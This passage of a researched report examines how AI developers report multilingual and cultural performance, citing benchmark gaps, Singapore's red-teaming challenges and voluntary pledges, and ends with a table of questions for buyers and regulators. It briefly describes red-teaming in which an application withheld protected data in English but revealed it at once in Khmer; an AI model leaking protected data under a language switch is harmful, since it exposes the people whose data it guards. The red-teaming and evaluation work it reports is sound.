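Developers report little about culture. Anthropic's card from September 2026 is more than 200 pages long and states that "output quality varies by language". Its table of contents lists two tests under multilingual performance: GMMLU, the multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions, and MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages. It has no heading for cultural or regional results. OpenAI's IndQA tests culture, but only for India.

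An average score across languages can hide large differences between them. On *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of practical common sense in more than 100 languages, the best model overall scored 91.7 per cent. The best result was 95.6 per cent for Western European languages but 80.2 per cent for Sub-Saharan African languages, an error rate four and a half times as high.

Public bodies have done more to involve local people. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in four models. They posed as ordinary users and wrote in English and in regional languages. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that participants flagged. Of the accepted replies, 69.4 per cent were in regional languages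 and 86.1 per cent took only one prompt to produce.

These figures don't show how many attempts produced nothing, so they are not failure rates. The scoring encouraged single prompts, and IMDA acknowledges that participants' command of each language influenced the split. The exercise is more useful as a source of test items, which is how IMDA plans to use it.

The next edition tested simulated applications instead of bare models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports early observations from more than 80 participants in 14 countries, who tried to extract protected data. In one example, attempts in English failed for over an hour, but the same application revealed its data immediately in Khmer. This is a single case, and the full report is due later in 2026.

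The main commitment companies have made is a voluntary pledge. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others signed it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. India's minister for information technology described one half of it as "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations", according to Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*. Bhatia and colleagues call the pledge the first of its kind and note that it isn't binding. They want independent evaluations, and for companies to publish detailed results from their own tests.

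The Frontier Model Forum advises AI developers to report results by language instead of as one total, and to validate models used as judges separately for each language and culture. This guidance has no legal force and covers only weapons and hacking risks. No law in force appears to require developers to publish how well their assistants serve each culture.

### Questions for a published claim

If a company claims that its assistant "works equally well for users in 40 countries", a buyer or regulator has to ask what the claim is based on.

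| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Did you test the model or the product? | The version, date, standing instructions, filters and search settings |
| Which people does each label cover? | A list of locales, and the intended ones with no test |
| Who decided the right answers? | The number of local respondents, their backgrounds and how far they agreed |
| What did each culture score? | Every score with its number of questions and margin of error, and the name of the worst |
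| How do you know the questions are equally hard? | Scores of residents who had no part in writing them |
| Who graded the long answers? | The grader's precision and recall against local readers in each language |
| What happens when no one names a country? | Separate results for bare questions, hints and named countries |
| How often does the product refuse or misunderstand? | Rates for harmful and harmless requests in each language |
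| What does a correct answer cost? | Price and waiting time in each locale |
| Do users benefit? | Results for real users in each place, with and without the product |
| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Some public questions, and access for independent evaluators |

Few companies could answer all of these questions today. A buyer serving one population needs only the answers for that population, and can fill some gaps by testing the product with its own questions before signing a contract. A regulator has to compare populations, so it should start with the scores for each culture and the evidence that the test questions are equally hard across cultures.
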